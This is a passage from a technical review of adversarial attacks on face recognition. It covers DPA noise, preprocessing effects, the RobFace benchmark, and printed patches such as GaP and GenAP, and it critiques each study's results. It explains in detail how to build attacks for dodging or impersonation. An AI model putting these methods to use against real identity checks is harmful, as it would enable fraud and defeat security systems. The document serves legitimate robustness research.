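$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|h_i(T(x')) - f_i(x_t)\big\|^2$$

Here $T$ transforms the input, $f_i$ is a surrogate, and $h_i$ is the same surrogate with altered feature maps. At each step DPA shifts every value $\omega$ in the chosen feature maps slightly in the direction that would have raised the previous step's loss:

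$$\omega \leftarrow \omega + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\omega L)$$

This makes each surrogate a little harder to mislead. As with any group of surrogates, noise that exploits a quirk of one model helps the attack little, because here it lowers only one of the 17 terms.

Zhou and colleagues built up the method in stages with MobileFace as the published surrogate. They attempted impersonation on LFW photographs, again with a noise limit of 10 and a FAR of 0.001. The last column is the average for four models hardened against adversarial attacks.

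| Surrogates | IR152 (%) | IRSE50 (%) | FaceNet (%) | Hardened models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published model only | 5.3 | 73.4 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| Published model and the final model of each run | 20.3 | 86.7 | 33.6 | 17.8 |
| All saved models | 35.9 | 91.3 | 67.9 | 32.9 |
| All saved models, with altered feature maps | 67.7 | 98.2 | 90.8 | 59.0 |

Zhou and colleagues credit the intermediate checkpoints for the improvement from the second row to the third. But the number of surrogates also rises from 3 to 17, and they did not test 17 fully trained models, so having more surrogates may explain part of the gain.

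The supplement to the preprint *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2024) has results for all four surrogates. The averages below are calculated from those results and cover the three ordinary models not used as the surrogate.

| Surrogate | Plain iterative noise (%) | Best of eight earlier attacks (%) | DPA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 14.6 | 33.6 | 95.4 |
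| IRSE50 | 42.3 | 68.4 | 87.5 |
| MobileFace | 28.7 | 49.5 | 85.6 |
| FaceNet | 8.6 | 32.7 | 54.8 |

DPA outperforms the other attacks by a wide margin, but it trains two extra networks on a face dataset, while the eight earlier attacks use only the published model. The comparison lists input diversity and DFANet separately and omits their combination, which was the strongest attack in Zhong and Deng's tests. Zhou and colleagues did include LGV, which also collects checkpoints. With MobileFace as the surrogate, however, LGV succeeded on only 19.6% of pairs on IRSE50, far below the 73.4% for plain noise, so outperforming it is weak evidence for DPA.

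### The same model behind a different face detector

Croft and colleagues point out that DPA, like earlier attacks with input diversity, assumes that the target system prepares photographs the way the attacker did. To test this assumption, they computed and evaluated attacks on the same ArcFace model and changed only the preprocessing. They used 3,000 CelebA-HQ photographs of 300 people, seven face detectors, and the dodging attacks MIM, TIP-IM and LowKey (a photo-protection method that also optimises a blurred copy of the image). The system cropped and resized faces but did not align them, and each detector had its own threshold at a FAR of 0.05.

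The worst cases were LowKey images computed on crops from the CenterFace or MediaPipe detectors. They always prevented a match when the system used the same detector, but only 22% of the time when it used OpenCV's detector. The table shows a more typical case, LowKey images computed on MTCNN crops. Similarity is measured against the unaltered photograph, so lower is better for the attacker.

| Detector in the target system | Similarity | ASR (%) | Similarity with remedy | ASR with remedy (%) |
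|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | -0.58 | 100 | -0.17 | 100 |
| RetinaFace | -0.01 | 99 | -0.07 | 100 |
| YOLO | 0.04 | 98 | -0.06 | 100 |
| OpenCV | 0.39 | 66 | 0.16 | 90 |
| CenterFace | 0.46 | 94 | 0.20 | 100 |
| Dlib | 0.56 | 96 | 0.27 | 100 |
| MediaPipe | 0.57 | 95 | 0.29 | 100 |

Changing the preprocessing weakens the attack much more than the success rates show. Switching from MTCNN to Dlib raises the similarity by 1.14 but lowers the success rate by only 4 points. OpenCV gives a lower similarity than Dlib but also a much lower success rate, presumably because its threshold is lower. A stricter FAR than 0.05 would make dodging even easier.

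The resizing method mattered far less. Croft and colleagues compared four ways of computing the smaller image's pixels: nearest-neighbour, bilinear, bicubic and area interpolation. Switching between them changed the average similarity by at most 0.12 and did not affect success rates. The one exception was MIM computed through nearest-neighbour resizing, which barely worked even when the system resized images the same way.

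The proposed remedy applies input diversity to preprocessing. At each step, the attack averages its loss over five crops from different detectors and four randomly resized copies. Croft and colleagues report an improvement of up to 27%, although the largest gain in their table of success rates is 24 points, for LowKey on OpenCV. The crops came from the same library of detectors used in the test, so the results don't show how well the remedy works on a detector the attacker has never used.

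Even a system that uses the same face detector as the attacker may crop the altered photograph differently, because the noise also affects the detector. When Croft and colleagues ran the MTCNN detector again on the altered images, the new face boxes overlapped the old ones by 93 to 94%. That small shift raised LowKey's average similarity from -0.58 to -0.30 and MIM's from -0.16 to 0.

### Why a small shift can undo the noise

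The recognition model receives pixels that the system computes from the photograph, at positions that depend on the crop and scale. Shrinking a photograph from 256 to 112 pixels across places these positions about 2.3 original pixels apart. Attack noise can change sign from one pixel to the next, and the optimisation tunes it for one set of positions. If the crop moves by a pixel, the model receives a different mixture of positive and negative changes, which may cancel out or no longer help the attack. The face looks almost the same, because it varies much more smoothly than the noise.

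Parlayıcı and colleagues isolated this effect by moving the sampling positions half an output pixel (1.14 pixels in the photograph) and changing nothing else. MIM's dodging success fell by 55.5 points on IR152, by 44.5 to 52 on IRSE50 and MobileFace, and by 11 on FaceNet. Interpolation matters little by comparison because it changes how the system combines neighbouring pixels, but not which part of the image it samples or at what scale.

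Parlayıcı and colleagues also passed 1,000 finished MIM images through a realistic pipeline that detects, aligns and crops the face. They had computed the attack on whole photographs with a noise limit of 16. Average dodging success fell from 54.8% to 24.4%. On a smaller sample, they added the pipeline's steps one by one. Discarding the noise outside the crop lowered success by 4.7 points, rotating the face by 1.5, and resampling the face at a new scale by 26.6.

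With alignment, success was 24.4% with MTCNN and 25.2% with RetinaFace, so the choice of detector made almost no difference. Because alignment brings every face to the same template, the 78-point drop that Croft and colleagues measured may not apply to systems that align. But MTCNN and RetinaFace already produced similar crops in the Croft study, so a comparison with OpenCV or CenterFace would be a harder test.

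An attacker can recover the lost success by including alignment in the optimisation. Parlayıcı and colleagues computed gradients through the alignment step, with small random shifts of the landmarks, and used the ordinary whole-image path for about half the steps. This raised MIM's success in the realistic pipeline from 24.4% to 74.6%. Input diversity alone also helps, since an attack computed on randomly rescaled images gave almost the same similarity in both pipelines. DPA also transforms its inputs, so it may be less fragile than MIM, but neither preprocessing study tested it.

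### What direct tests measure

A test that feeds an aligned crop straight into the model keeps the sampling positions that the attack was tuned for. It measures transfer between recognition networks but skips the detection, cropping and resizing that a complete system would apply to the altered photograph, so it probably overstates how well fine noise would work against such a system.

Testing can also understate an attack's success. TIP-IM computes its noise on an aligned crop and pastes it back into the photograph. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that testing on whole, unaligned photographs understated its success by 25.2 points. Shared input sizes can also distort comparisons between target models. FaceNet takes larger images than the other three standard models, so it samples the photograph at different positions. When Parlayıcı and colleagues made it use the same positions as the others,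 MIM lost 28.5 points on moving to the realistic pipeline, up from 9.5. Some apparent transfer between networks therefore comes from their shared input size.

These errors affect some attacks more than others. Moving the sampling positions by half a pixel lowered the success rates of the make-up attacks AMT-GAN and DiffAM by only 2.0 and 1.2 points. Smoother noise lost only 0.4 points, compared with 31.2 for fine noise, but it was also less successful in the direct test, at 41.3% against 60.1%. A direct test can therefore favour fine noise over the smoother changes that a generator tends to make.

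Noise can survive preprocessing that the attacker knows nothing about. Zhong and Deng altered 4,069 LFW photographs with their transfer attacks, mapping the noise from aligned faces back into the full pictures, and published the result as a test set called TALFW. They submitted the photographs to four commercial services, which did their own detection and cropping. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on this test. Amazon's accuracy fell from 99.5% on the original pairs to 69.3%, and Face++'s fell from 97.0% to 73.9%.

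### RobFace: estimating robustness from a fixed set

TALFW shows that a system is vulnerable, but its scores were not calibrated against any other measure of robustness. *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) introduces RobFace, a fixed set of images. Its scores are meant to track robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that a system still judges correctly. Measuring robust accuracy directly requires a new white-box attack on every system. RobFace only requires running the system on stored images, which takes about 0.3% of the time.

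The set covers eight kinds of change: two types of bounded noise, glasses, masks, lighting, lens distortion, age and pose. For each kind, Zhang and Sun started from 6,000 face pairs and used one recognition model to generate up to 100 altered versions of each, from barely to highly effective. A genetic algorithm then searched for a small subset $S$ that best reproduced the known robustness of five systems:

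$$\max_{S}\ \mathrm{corr}\big(\tilde r_S(h_j),\ r(h_j)\big), \qquad j = 1,\dots,5$$

Here $\tilde r_S(h_j)$ is the share of samples in $S$ that system $h_j$ judges correctly, and $r(h_j)$ is its robust accuracy under a standard white-box attack. The objective also favoured subsets that separate the systems clearly and samples that mislead many of them. Each final subset contains between 1,251 and 3,360 samples.

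Across all the systems tested, the correlation between RobFace scores and robust accuracy ranged from 0.90 for glasses to 0.99 for masks, age, pose and lighting. These figures include the five systems used to choose the samples. The average on the other systems was 0.95, but a correlation over so few systems is fragile. When Zhang and Sun dropped the two extra preferences from the objective for glasses, the correlation was 1.0 on the five systems used to choose the samples and -0.83 on the rest. For lighting, RobFace ranked the systems well even though its scores differed visibly from their robust accuracy, so it is better suited to comparing systems than to predicting how often an attack on one will succeed.

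A developer could also train a system on the published samples. When Zhang and Sun did this with one system, its score on glasses rose from 0 to 0.98, but it scored 0.52 on a new subset selected with a different random seed. They attribute the remaining gain to improved robustness, but the new subset came from the same pool of candidates, so familiarity with similar images may explain some of that gain.

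Like other direct tests, RobFace gives a score that does not reflect the system's own detector or alignment. In Zhang and Sun's worked example, the samples are ready-made crops of 112 by 112 pixels that go straight into the recognition network.

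## A printed forehead patch: GaP

Noise that changes each pixel by only a few units is too faint to print. In 2016, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime*, misled a face classifier with an average change of 1.7 per pixel, but printing and scanning introduced an average error of 22.9. They therefore recoloured only a pair of eyeglass frames, which covered about 6.5% of the image and could change by any amount. They had full access to the networks and optimised each pattern over many photographs of the wearer, penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels and colours that a printer cannot reproduce. Three of the researchers then wore printed frames in a room without outside windows. The networks failed to recognise them in 80 to 100% of the photographs, although one wearer needed larger frames to mislead one of the two networks.

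Komkov and Petiushko (2019), in *AdvHat*, used a rectangular colour sticker worn on a hat, and Pautov, Melnikov and colleagues (2019), in *On adversarial patches*, compared greyscale patches on eyeglasses, the forehead and the nose. Both teams attacked the same public ArcFace model with access to its parameters and fitted each pattern to one wearer. The hat sticker lowered the similarity to the wearer's own photograph by more than 0.5 for eight of ten people, compared with wearing the hat alone. The forehead patch lowered the similarity from between 0.65 and 0.70 to an average of 0.32, but was tested in only three photographs, and the nose patch stopped working once printed. Both teams found that a patch works better the closer it is to the eyes. When Komkov and Petiushko optimised the sticker's height, it always moved down towards the eyes, and the finished patterns looked like raised eyebrows.

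### Building the pattern from blobs

Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, also used a greyscale forehead patch against ArcFace, but did without gradients. Their dodging attack, GaP (short for Gaussian Patch), needs only the similarity scores that the model returns for pairs of images. It builds the pattern from soft-edged elliptical spots called Gaussian blobs:

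$$g(u,v) = A\,\exp\left(-\frac{u^2}{2\sigma_1^2}-\frac{v^2}{2\sigma_2^2}\right)$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are distances from the blob's centre along its two axes, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ set its width and height, and $A$ sets how strongly the blob changes the brightness.

The search starts from a blank patch. In each round, the algorithm draws a batch of blobs with random positions, sizes, angles and strengths. It adds each one separately to the left half of the current patch, mirrors the result onto the right half, and pastes the candidate patch $P$ into two photographs of the same person, $I_1$ and $I_2$. It then adds up four similarities:

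$$L(P) = \sum_{i=1}^{2}\sum_{j=1}^{2} \cos\big(f(I_i^P),\ f(I_j)\big)$$

$I_i^P$ is photograph $i$ with the patch, so the sum compares each patched photograph with both unpatched ones. The algorithm keeps the blob that gives the lowest sum, and the next round builds on it. Suppose the sum is 2.60 and three trial blobs would change it to 2.63, 2.58 and 2.51. The algorithm keeps the third and discards the others.

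A greedy search like this can reach a pattern that adding any single blob would not improve, even though a very different pattern would work better. The algorithm therefore restarts from a blank patch at fixed intervals and keeps the best patch from all its attempts.

*Black-Box Face Recovery from Identity Features* (Razzhigaev, Kireev and colleagues, 2020), which shares two authors with GaP, used blobs to reconstruct a person's face from its embedding. At each step, it added the blob that brought the image's embedding closest to the target. The paper also tested sine waves, polynomials and random noise as building blocks, but only blobs worked well. *Darker than Black-Box* (2021) recovered faces from similarity scores alone. It introduced multiple starts because a single search sometimes ended in the wrong face.

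Kaznacheev and colleagues report in one part of the paper that a patch takes about 10,000 queries, and in another that it takes 20,000. At 32 queries a round, that is roughly 300 to 600 rounds. They define a query as one comparison of two images, and the loss needs four comparisons for every candidate. If they counted candidates instead of comparisons, the true number of queries could be four times higher.

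They also call the patch universal, meaning that one pattern should work on any wearer. But their published algorithm takes photographs of a single person, and they do not say whether everyone in the physical trial wore the same pattern.

### Why smoothness, symmetry and lack of colour might help

Printers and cameras blend neighbouring points, and every change of distance or pose alters which points the camera samples. Broad blobs look much the same afterwards, while fine noise tends to average out. Parlayıcı and colleagues tested a half-pixel shift, which is a digital version of this effect, and found that it hurt fine noise far more than smoother noise. Komkov and Petiushko, like Pautov and colleagues, had to penalise abrupt changes to get a smooth pattern. GaP's patterns are smooth because they are made of blobs, as long as the blobs are not too narrow.

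Pautov and colleagues chose greyscale because a printer reproduces fewer colours than a screen and the camera then alters them again. A grey pattern can still lose contrast or take on a tint from the lighting, but it doesn't depend on exact hues. An attacker also seems to lose little by giving up colour. When Razzhigaev and colleagues compared photographs with greyscale copies, most of the embeddings hardly changed.

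Symmetry could help when the wearer turns their head. The far side of the forehead then looks narrower to the camera, but the near side still shows half of the pattern, and that half contains all the information in the whole. This is only a plausible explanation, because Kaznacheev and colleagues tested their design choices on digital LFW photographs, not printed patches.

| Version of GaP | ASR on ArcFace (%) | ASR on FaceNet (%) |
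|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, greyscale, with restarts | 80.7 | 86.4 |
| In colour | 70.1 | 58.2 |
| Not symmetric | 65.4 | 68.5 |
| Without restarts | 58.0 | 68.7 |

A search without the greyscale or symmetry restriction can still find every patch that the restricted search can, so with unlimited queries it could do at least as well on ArcFace. The freer searches did worse because they had more patches to explore. The ArcFace column therefore shows that the restrictions make the search more efficient, but not whether they help when the patch is printed.

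The FaceNet column is more informative about transfer. Allowing colour lowered the result by 10.6 points on ArcFace but by 28.2 on FaceNet, as one would expect if the search used colour to exploit quirks of ArcFace. The FaceNet figures may be provisional, since Kaznacheev and colleagues say the detailed numbers are still in preparation.

### Digital results and the effect of covering the forehead

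Any patch hides part of the face, which may explain some of its success regardless of its pattern. For example, when Sharif and colleagues tried randomly coloured glasses on the commercial service Face++, dodging worked immediately for several images.

Kaznacheev and colleagues did test for this on digital photographs. One control was a plain rectangle, which they describe as grey in one place and as random noise in another. The other, the forehead graft, was a piece of forehead from another person's photograph. The table gives the success rates, but they don't report the thresholds or the FAR for these results.

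| Model and dataset | Plain rectangle (%) | Forehead graft (%) | GaP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, LFW | 2.3 | 5.7 | 80.7 |
| ArcFace, CelebA | 2.4 | 6.0 | 69.0 |
| FaceNet, LFW | 15.9 | 68.2 | 86.4 |
| FaceNet, CelebA | 23.8 | 64.3 | 86.9 |
| SphereFace, LFW | 29.4 | 58.1 | 98.9 |

On ArcFace, the controls almost never prevented a match, so nearly all of GaP's success there comes from the optimised pattern. On FaceNet, grafting on someone else's forehead, with no optimisation, prevented a match 68.2% of the time on LFW, and GaP added only 18 points. Much of what looks like transfer from ArcFace to FaceNet may therefore come from FaceNet's general sensitivity to unfamiliar skin and texture above the eyes. The evidence for transfer is stronger on SphereFace, where GaP beat the graft by 41 points.

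Kaznacheev and colleagues also compare GaP with the attack in *Adversarial Sticker* (Wei, Guo and Yu, 2021), which pastes shop-bought stickers on faces and optimises only their position and angle. With the best sticker, dodging succeeded against FaceNet for 76.3% of LFW photographs, about 10 points less than GaP. But Wei and colleagues searched separately for each photograph and queried FaceNet itself, an average of 478 times per success, so their figure does not measure transfer. For SphereFace, Kaznacheev and colleagues mistakenly list the sticker's CelebA result, 72.9%, under LFW, where the result was 64.1%. The sticker study is more relevant to occlusion, because it shows that a pattern nobody designed to mislead a network can often defeat FaceNet if it is in the right place.

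GaP's effect also depends on which part of the forehead it covers. Kaznacheev and colleagues trimmed the patch from different sides and measured the average similarity on digital photographs. Removing the lower edge, just above the eyebrows, almost eliminated the effect, while removing the top made little difference. A narrow band at the lower centre kept most of the effect. This agrees with the results for the earlier hat and forehead patches, and with the masking experiments of Zhang and colleagues, in which covering the eyebrows did the most damage to recognition. GaP is weak evidence that attacks can succeed through identity-insensitive regions because, although it leaves the eyes, nose and mouth untouched, its most effective part borders the eyebrows, which are among the features that recognition models use most.

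### The physical trial

Ten people wore the printed patch while walking towards a camera and moving their heads naturally within a 15-degree range. Kaznacheev and colleagues recorded 60-second videos of each person under room lighting and in outdoor daylight. They then compared the frames with the faces in LFW or CelebA, to which they had added ten reference photographs of each participant. The table gives the share of frames that the model assigned to the wrong person.

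| Gallery and lighting | ArcFace (%) | FaceNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LFW, indoors | 63.4 | 92.0 |
| LFW, outdoors | 65.5 | 96.0 |
| CelebA, indoors | 66.6 | 99.1 |
| CelebA, outdoors | 71.6 | 99.4 |

The ArcFace results are good evidence that the pattern survives printing and moderate changes of pose and light. The trial also captured the patch with a camera, unlike a digital test on ready-made crops. The search had not simulated printing, camera capture or changes of pose and light, whereas Komkov and Petiushko varied the sticker's bend, angle and position during optimisation.

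Kaznacheev and colleagues do not report the number of frames. One video per person and condition at 30 frames a second would give 36,000, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the trial is effectively a test on ten people. They also give no average fall in similarity, though they plot ArcFace's score falling during the search and show video frames in which the wearer resembles strangers from CelebA more than their own reference photograph. A misidentified frame could mean a large or small fall, depending on how similar the nearest stranger in the gallery is.

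For the same reason, the difference between the digital and physical rates does not measure the effect of printing. The digital test checked whether the similarity fell below a threshold. The physical trial was an identification test, in which the patch succeeds whenever anyone else in the gallery scores higher than the wearer. This change of task could explain why FaceNet's error rate rose from 86% in the digital LFW test to at least 92% in the physical trial. A larger gallery also contains more potential lookalikes, which may be why the rates were higher with CelebA.

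The trial had no occlusion control, because Kaznacheev and colleagues report no error rates for the same people walking without a patch, with a blank one or with a printed forehead graft. This probably matters little for ArcFace, where the digital controls rarely worked, but it matters a great deal for FaceNet, because nobody knows how many of those frames it would have misidentified anyway.

Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) used such controls in *Adversarial Camouflage*, photographing 20 people with bare faces, with a random painted pattern and with optimised patterns. Two versions of FaceNet recognised about 99% of bare faces and 90% of those with the random pattern, but only 49 to 55% of those with the most effective optimised pattern. In that study, the design of the pattern clearly mattered more than the presence of paint.

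### Black-box access and one unseen model

Kaznacheev and colleagues describe their setting as strictly black-box, but the term covers two different situations in their results. They had no access to ArcFace's parameters, but they sent it thousands of queries and adjusted the patch based on its outputs. The ArcFace results therefore show what an attacker can do to a system that returns similarity scores and allows many queries, but they are not evidence of transfer. The search did not use FaceNet or SphereFace, so only the results on those two models test whether the patch works on a system the attacker has never queried.

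Other work uses the term for the first situation only. When Sharif and colleagues extended their glasses attack to a black-box setting, they queried Face++ itself, and their digital impersonations took between 25 and 134 queries on average. An attacker interested in transfer doesn't really need to limit their access to the surrogate, because ArcFace's parameters are public. GaP's gradient-free search shows that an attacker can manage with less information, but it doesn't affect the strength of the transfer result.

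Kaznacheev and colleagues acknowledge that they validated transfer only between ArcFace and FaceNet, although they also report the digital result for SphereFace. They did not test commercial systems or vision transformers, a newer type of network. Every physical transfer result comes from FaceNet, which did 28 to 33 percentage points worse than the model the patch was made for. Attacks usually weaken on unseen models, as the hat sticker did when Komkov and Petiushko tried it on other public networks. This patch worked better on the unseen model, which suggests that FaceNet is unusually easy to mislead.

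FaceNet also did worse than other models in the face-paint trial. Borsukiewicz and colleagues optimised their most effective pattern on a transformer, which still recognised 91% of the painted faces, far more than either version of FaceNet. IResNet100, which has the same kind of architecture as GaP's ArcFace model, recognised 95%. But in Zhou and colleagues' noise experiments, FaceNet was among the hardest models to fool into matching a face to a chosen person. Its weakness seems specific to dodging with visible patterns on the face, which is the kind of attack GaP uses. Success on FaceNet is therefore a poor guide to how well the patch would work against a current recognition system.

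## Patches drawn by a face generator: GenAP and SAP-DIFF

GaP builds its patch from soft grey blobs, whereas GenAP (generative adversarial patch) builds one from pieces of a face that StyleGAN2 can draw. When an attacker optimises a patch's pixels directly, the patch nearly always misleads the surrogate but often fails on other models. Xiao and colleagues designed GenAP to fix this problem for attackers who can neither inspect nor query the target model.

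### Why directly optimised patches overfit

A direct attack raises the surrogate's similarity score by changing only the pixels inside the mask. Xiao and colleagues did this with MIM, adding input diversity and a blur that smooths the gradient. They found two signs that the resulting pixel patches overfit the surrogate.

The starting image affected how well the patches transferred. With ArcFace as the surrogate, patches that started from the attacker's own face achieved impersonation on CosFace for 36.75% of CelebA-HQ pairs, compared with 49.75% for patches that started from the target person's face. Both versions succeeded every time on ArcFace, so the attacker could not have known from the surrogate's results which one was better.

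Changing the starting image in this comparison also shifts the set of permitted patches, because each pixel could differ from the starting image by at most 40 out of 255. Xiao and colleagues point out that a search without this limit could reach every patch in either set, yet its patches transferred worse than those from the limited search.

The effect of the limit was the other sign that the patches were overfitting to ArcFace. On 200 LFW pairs, success on CosFace and FaceNet rose as Xiao and colleagues allowed larger changes, peaked at a limit of about 40, and then fell. A larger limit still permits every patch that a smaller one does, so good patches remained available, but the search produced patches that suited only ArcFace.

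### Searching the generator's codes

GenAP keeps the mask $M$ but requires the generator $G$ to produce everything inside it. With $f$ as the surrogate, the attacker searches for a code $w$:

$$\max_{w}\ \cos\big(f(x \odot (1-M) + G(w) \odot M),\ f(x_t)\big)$$

The search starts from a random code. At each step, StyleGAN2 draws a complete face, and the algorithm copies the part inside the mask onto the attacker's photograph and measures how similar the result is to the target person. It then adjusts the code to raise that similarity. The algorithm discards the rest of the generated face, so that part's appearance doesn't affect the similarity.

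Xiao and colleagues searched the W+ space together with StyleGAN2's noise inputs, which control fine details such as single hairs.

An attack that searches a compact face model can still depend on its starting point. In *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023) searched the coefficients of a 3D face model. Starting from the target's face instead of the attacker's raised success on ArcFace from 42.75% to 86.25%. Xiao and colleagues do not report how much GenAP's results vary between random starts.

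### Impersonation results

The main test used 400 pairs of different people and a glasses-shaped mask. As a control, Xiao and colleagues pasted the same region of the target person's photograph onto the attacker's, without optimisation. The table gives success rates on CelebA-HQ with ArcFace as the surrogate. Aliyun and Face++ are commercial services.

| Patch | CosFace (%) | FaceNet (%) | Face++ (%) | Aliyun (%) |
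|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's own features, pasted | 37.00 | 30.00 | 24.25 | 9.00 |
| Pixel patch, started from the attacker | 36.75 | 27.25 | 19.00 | 6.50 |
| Pixel patch, started from the target | 49.75 | 34.25 | 25.25 | 7.50 |
| GenAP | 58.25 | 46.25 | 34.25 | 17.00 |

GenAP beat the ordinary pixel patch by 10.5 to 21.5 points, but that patch is a weak baseline because, on all four systems, it did no better than pasting in the target's eye region. The comparison with pasting is more informative because it shows how much the optimisation added. GenAP beat pasting by 21 points on CosFace, 16 on FaceNet, 10 on Face++ and 8 on Aliyun. Its lead over the pixel patch that started from the target was 8.5 to 12 points.

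GenAP and the two pixel patches ranked similarly on LFW, but all the rates were lower, with GenAP reaching 50% on CosFace and 40% on FaceNet. The order also held for a respirator-shaped mask over the lower face, where GenAP reached 48.5% on CosFace and 30.25% on FaceNet for CelebA-HQ pairs. Identification was harder, which required the target person to score higher than everyone else in a gallery of 400 people. With the glasses, Xiao and colleagues measured 34.25% on CosFace and 27.5% on FaceNet for this task.

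Adding input diversity to GenAP lowered its success rate to 53% on CosFace and 41% on FaceNet. The same technique roughly doubled the success rate in Zhong and Deng's noise experiments. If input diversity and the generator both work by preventing overfitting, the generator may leave little for input diversity to improve.

Dodging was much easier. GenAP stopped Face++ from matching 79.75% of pairs and Aliyun from matching 99%, compared with 16.25% and 73.5% for the pixel patch. However, a generated patch covers the wearer's features with someone else's, and Xiao and colleagues did not test how often a stranger's eye region would prevent a match without optimisation. In the GaP study, an unoptimised forehead from another person defeated FaceNet on most LFW photographs.

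### The exception: FaceNet as the surrogate

GenAP lost most of its advantage in impersonation when Xiao and colleagues computed the patches on FaceNet. The rates are again for CelebA-HQ.

| Patch | ArcFace (%) | CosFace (%) | Face++ (%) | Aliyun (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's own features, pasted | 47.25 | 37.00 | 24.25 | 9.00 |
| Pixel patch, started from the attacker | 18.00 | 22.00 | 11.75 | 4.50 |
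| Pixel patch, started from the target | 30.00 | 33.00 | 17.25 | 5.00 |
| GenAP | 27.50 | 24.50 | 12.50 | 6.00 |

The pixel patch that started from the target beat GenAP on three of the four systems. Pasting beat every optimised patch on all four, so an attacker with only FaceNet as a surrogate would have done better to paste than to optimise. On LFW, GenAP matched or beat both pixel patches, but pasting still beat it on every system except Aliyun.

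Xiao and colleagues note the exception but don't explain it. It shows that face-like patches don't transfer well from every surrogate. GenAP also succeeded less often against FaceNet itself, for 90.25% of pairs compared with 100% on ArcFace and CosFace. FaceNet was also the weakest surrogate for DPA's noise, so the cause may be how FaceNet differs from the other models rather than the generator.

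### Cars, faces and random weights

Face-like content is only one possible reason for GenAP's success. A generator also makes a patch smoother and narrows the search, which could reduce overfitting even if the patch doesn't look like a face. To separate these explanations, Xiao and colleagues kept StyleGAN2's architecture and latent space and changed only its parameters. They compared a generator trained on faces with one trained on photographs of cars and one with random parameters. They used all three to make patches for impersonating people from CelebA-HQ, with ArcFace as the surrogate.

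| Generator | ArcFace, white-box (%) | CosFace (%) | FaceNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 26.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained on cars | 98.50 | 9.50 | 10.75 |
| Trained on faces | 100.00 | 58.25 | 46.25 |

The car generator's patches misled ArcFace almost every time, so the generator had enough freedom for the attack. But about nine in ten of these patches failed on each unseen model. Ordinary pixel patches, made without a generator, transferred far better, with success rates of 36.75% and 27.25%. The car generator's results on LFW were almost the same, with 98.25% on ArcFace and 6.25% and 8% on the other two models.

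Restricting the search space and training the generator on real photographs are therefore not enough for transfer. The content of those photographs also matters. ArcFace evidently treats some car textures as evidence of a particular person's identity, but CosFace and FaceNet rarely treat the same textures that way. This fits the view that models trained on faces respond more similarly to facial features than to other patterns.

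The experiment does not show which property of the face patches made them more effective. A face generator can draw eyes and eyebrows like the target person's, while a car generator cannot, and the pasting control shows that the target's real features already produce many matches. Resemblance to the target may therefore matter more than face-like features in general. But GenAP's lead over pasting and the dodging results, where there is no target to resemble, suggest that resemblance is not the whole explanation. Repeating the car test for dodging would help to settle the question.

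An experiment on ordinary image classifiers also suggests that content related to the target matters. Xiao and colleagues placed a 12-by-12-pixel patch on 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 images and tried to make four unseen classifiers output a chosen class. Patches from a generator set to draw that class succeeded 42 to 59% of the time, compared with 17 to 22% without that setting and 21 to 35% for pixel patches. But the generator without that setting also did poorly on the surrogate, and its search used a different latent space, so content explains only part of the gap.

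### How much freedom the generator needs

Training the generator on faces does not guarantee success either. Patches from ProGAN, an older face generator with a single latent space, misled ArcFace on only 67.5% of CelebA-HQ pairs and CosFace on 23.75%. The original StyleGAN came close to StyleGAN2, with 100% on ArcFace and 55% on CosFace.

Xiao and colleagues then compared StyleGAN2's latent spaces on the same task.

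| Latent space | ArcFace, white-box (%) | CosFace (%) | FaceNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 41.75 | 11.25 | 8.00 |
| W | 95.75 | 47.75 | 38.25 |
| W+ | 100.00 | 57.50 | 46.25 |
| Noise inputs only | 20.75 | 5.00 | 4.50 |
| W+ and noise inputs | 100.00 | 58.25 | 46.25 |

Z and W codes both have 512 numbers, so size alone cannot explain the large gap between them. A search in W can reach codes that StyleGAN2's mapping network would never produce, and it does not have to work back through that network, which probably makes the search easier. Most of the benefit comes from moving the search out of Z, since W+ is far larger than W but adds only 8 to 10 points on the unseen models. On LFW, W+ did slightly worse than W on FaceNet (38.25% against 39%).

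Giving pixel patches more freedom eventually hurt transfer, but the freest of these latent spaces gave the best or nearly the best transfer. The generator presumably keeps even a W+ patch face-like enough to limit overfitting. This result is for small patches, and a different space may suit edits to a whole face, where the picture must also stay recognisable to people.

SemanticAdv, an earlier attack that blends the internal features of an original face and an edited one, also had too little freedom. When Xiao and colleagues confined it to the glasses region, it succeeded for 82% of 100 pairs on ArcFace and 19% on CosFace, compared with 100% and 51% for GenAP. They attribute the difference to SemanticAdv's design, which keeps changes too slight to notice, a restriction that a visible patch does not need.

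### Printed glasses

In the GenAP paper's physical test, one volunteer wore printed glasses made to impersonate three people from CelebA-HQ. Xiao and colleagues filmed him from the front and took 100 random frames for each target. They compared the best pixel patch with the version of GenAP that uses input diversity, both computed on ArcFace. The table gives average cosine similarities to the target, not success rates.

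| Target model and patch | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosFace, pixel patch | 0.168 | 0.182 | 0.041 |
| CosFace, GenAP | 0.272 | 0.214 | 0.120 |
| FaceNet, pixel patch | 0.233 | -0.039 | 0.322 |
| FaceNet, GenAP | 0.228 | 0.246 | 0.334 |

GenAP scored higher in five of the six comparisons, but two of the three differences on FaceNet were only about 0.01 or less. Xiao and colleagues do not give thresholds with these scores, so we don't know what share of frames would have passed. All three FaceNet averages are below the FaceNet thresholds used elsewhere, about 0.41 to 0.42, so the typical frame would not have matched if a similar threshold applied here. They also give no score for the volunteer without glasses, so the test shows which patch worked better after printing but not how much either one raised the similarity.

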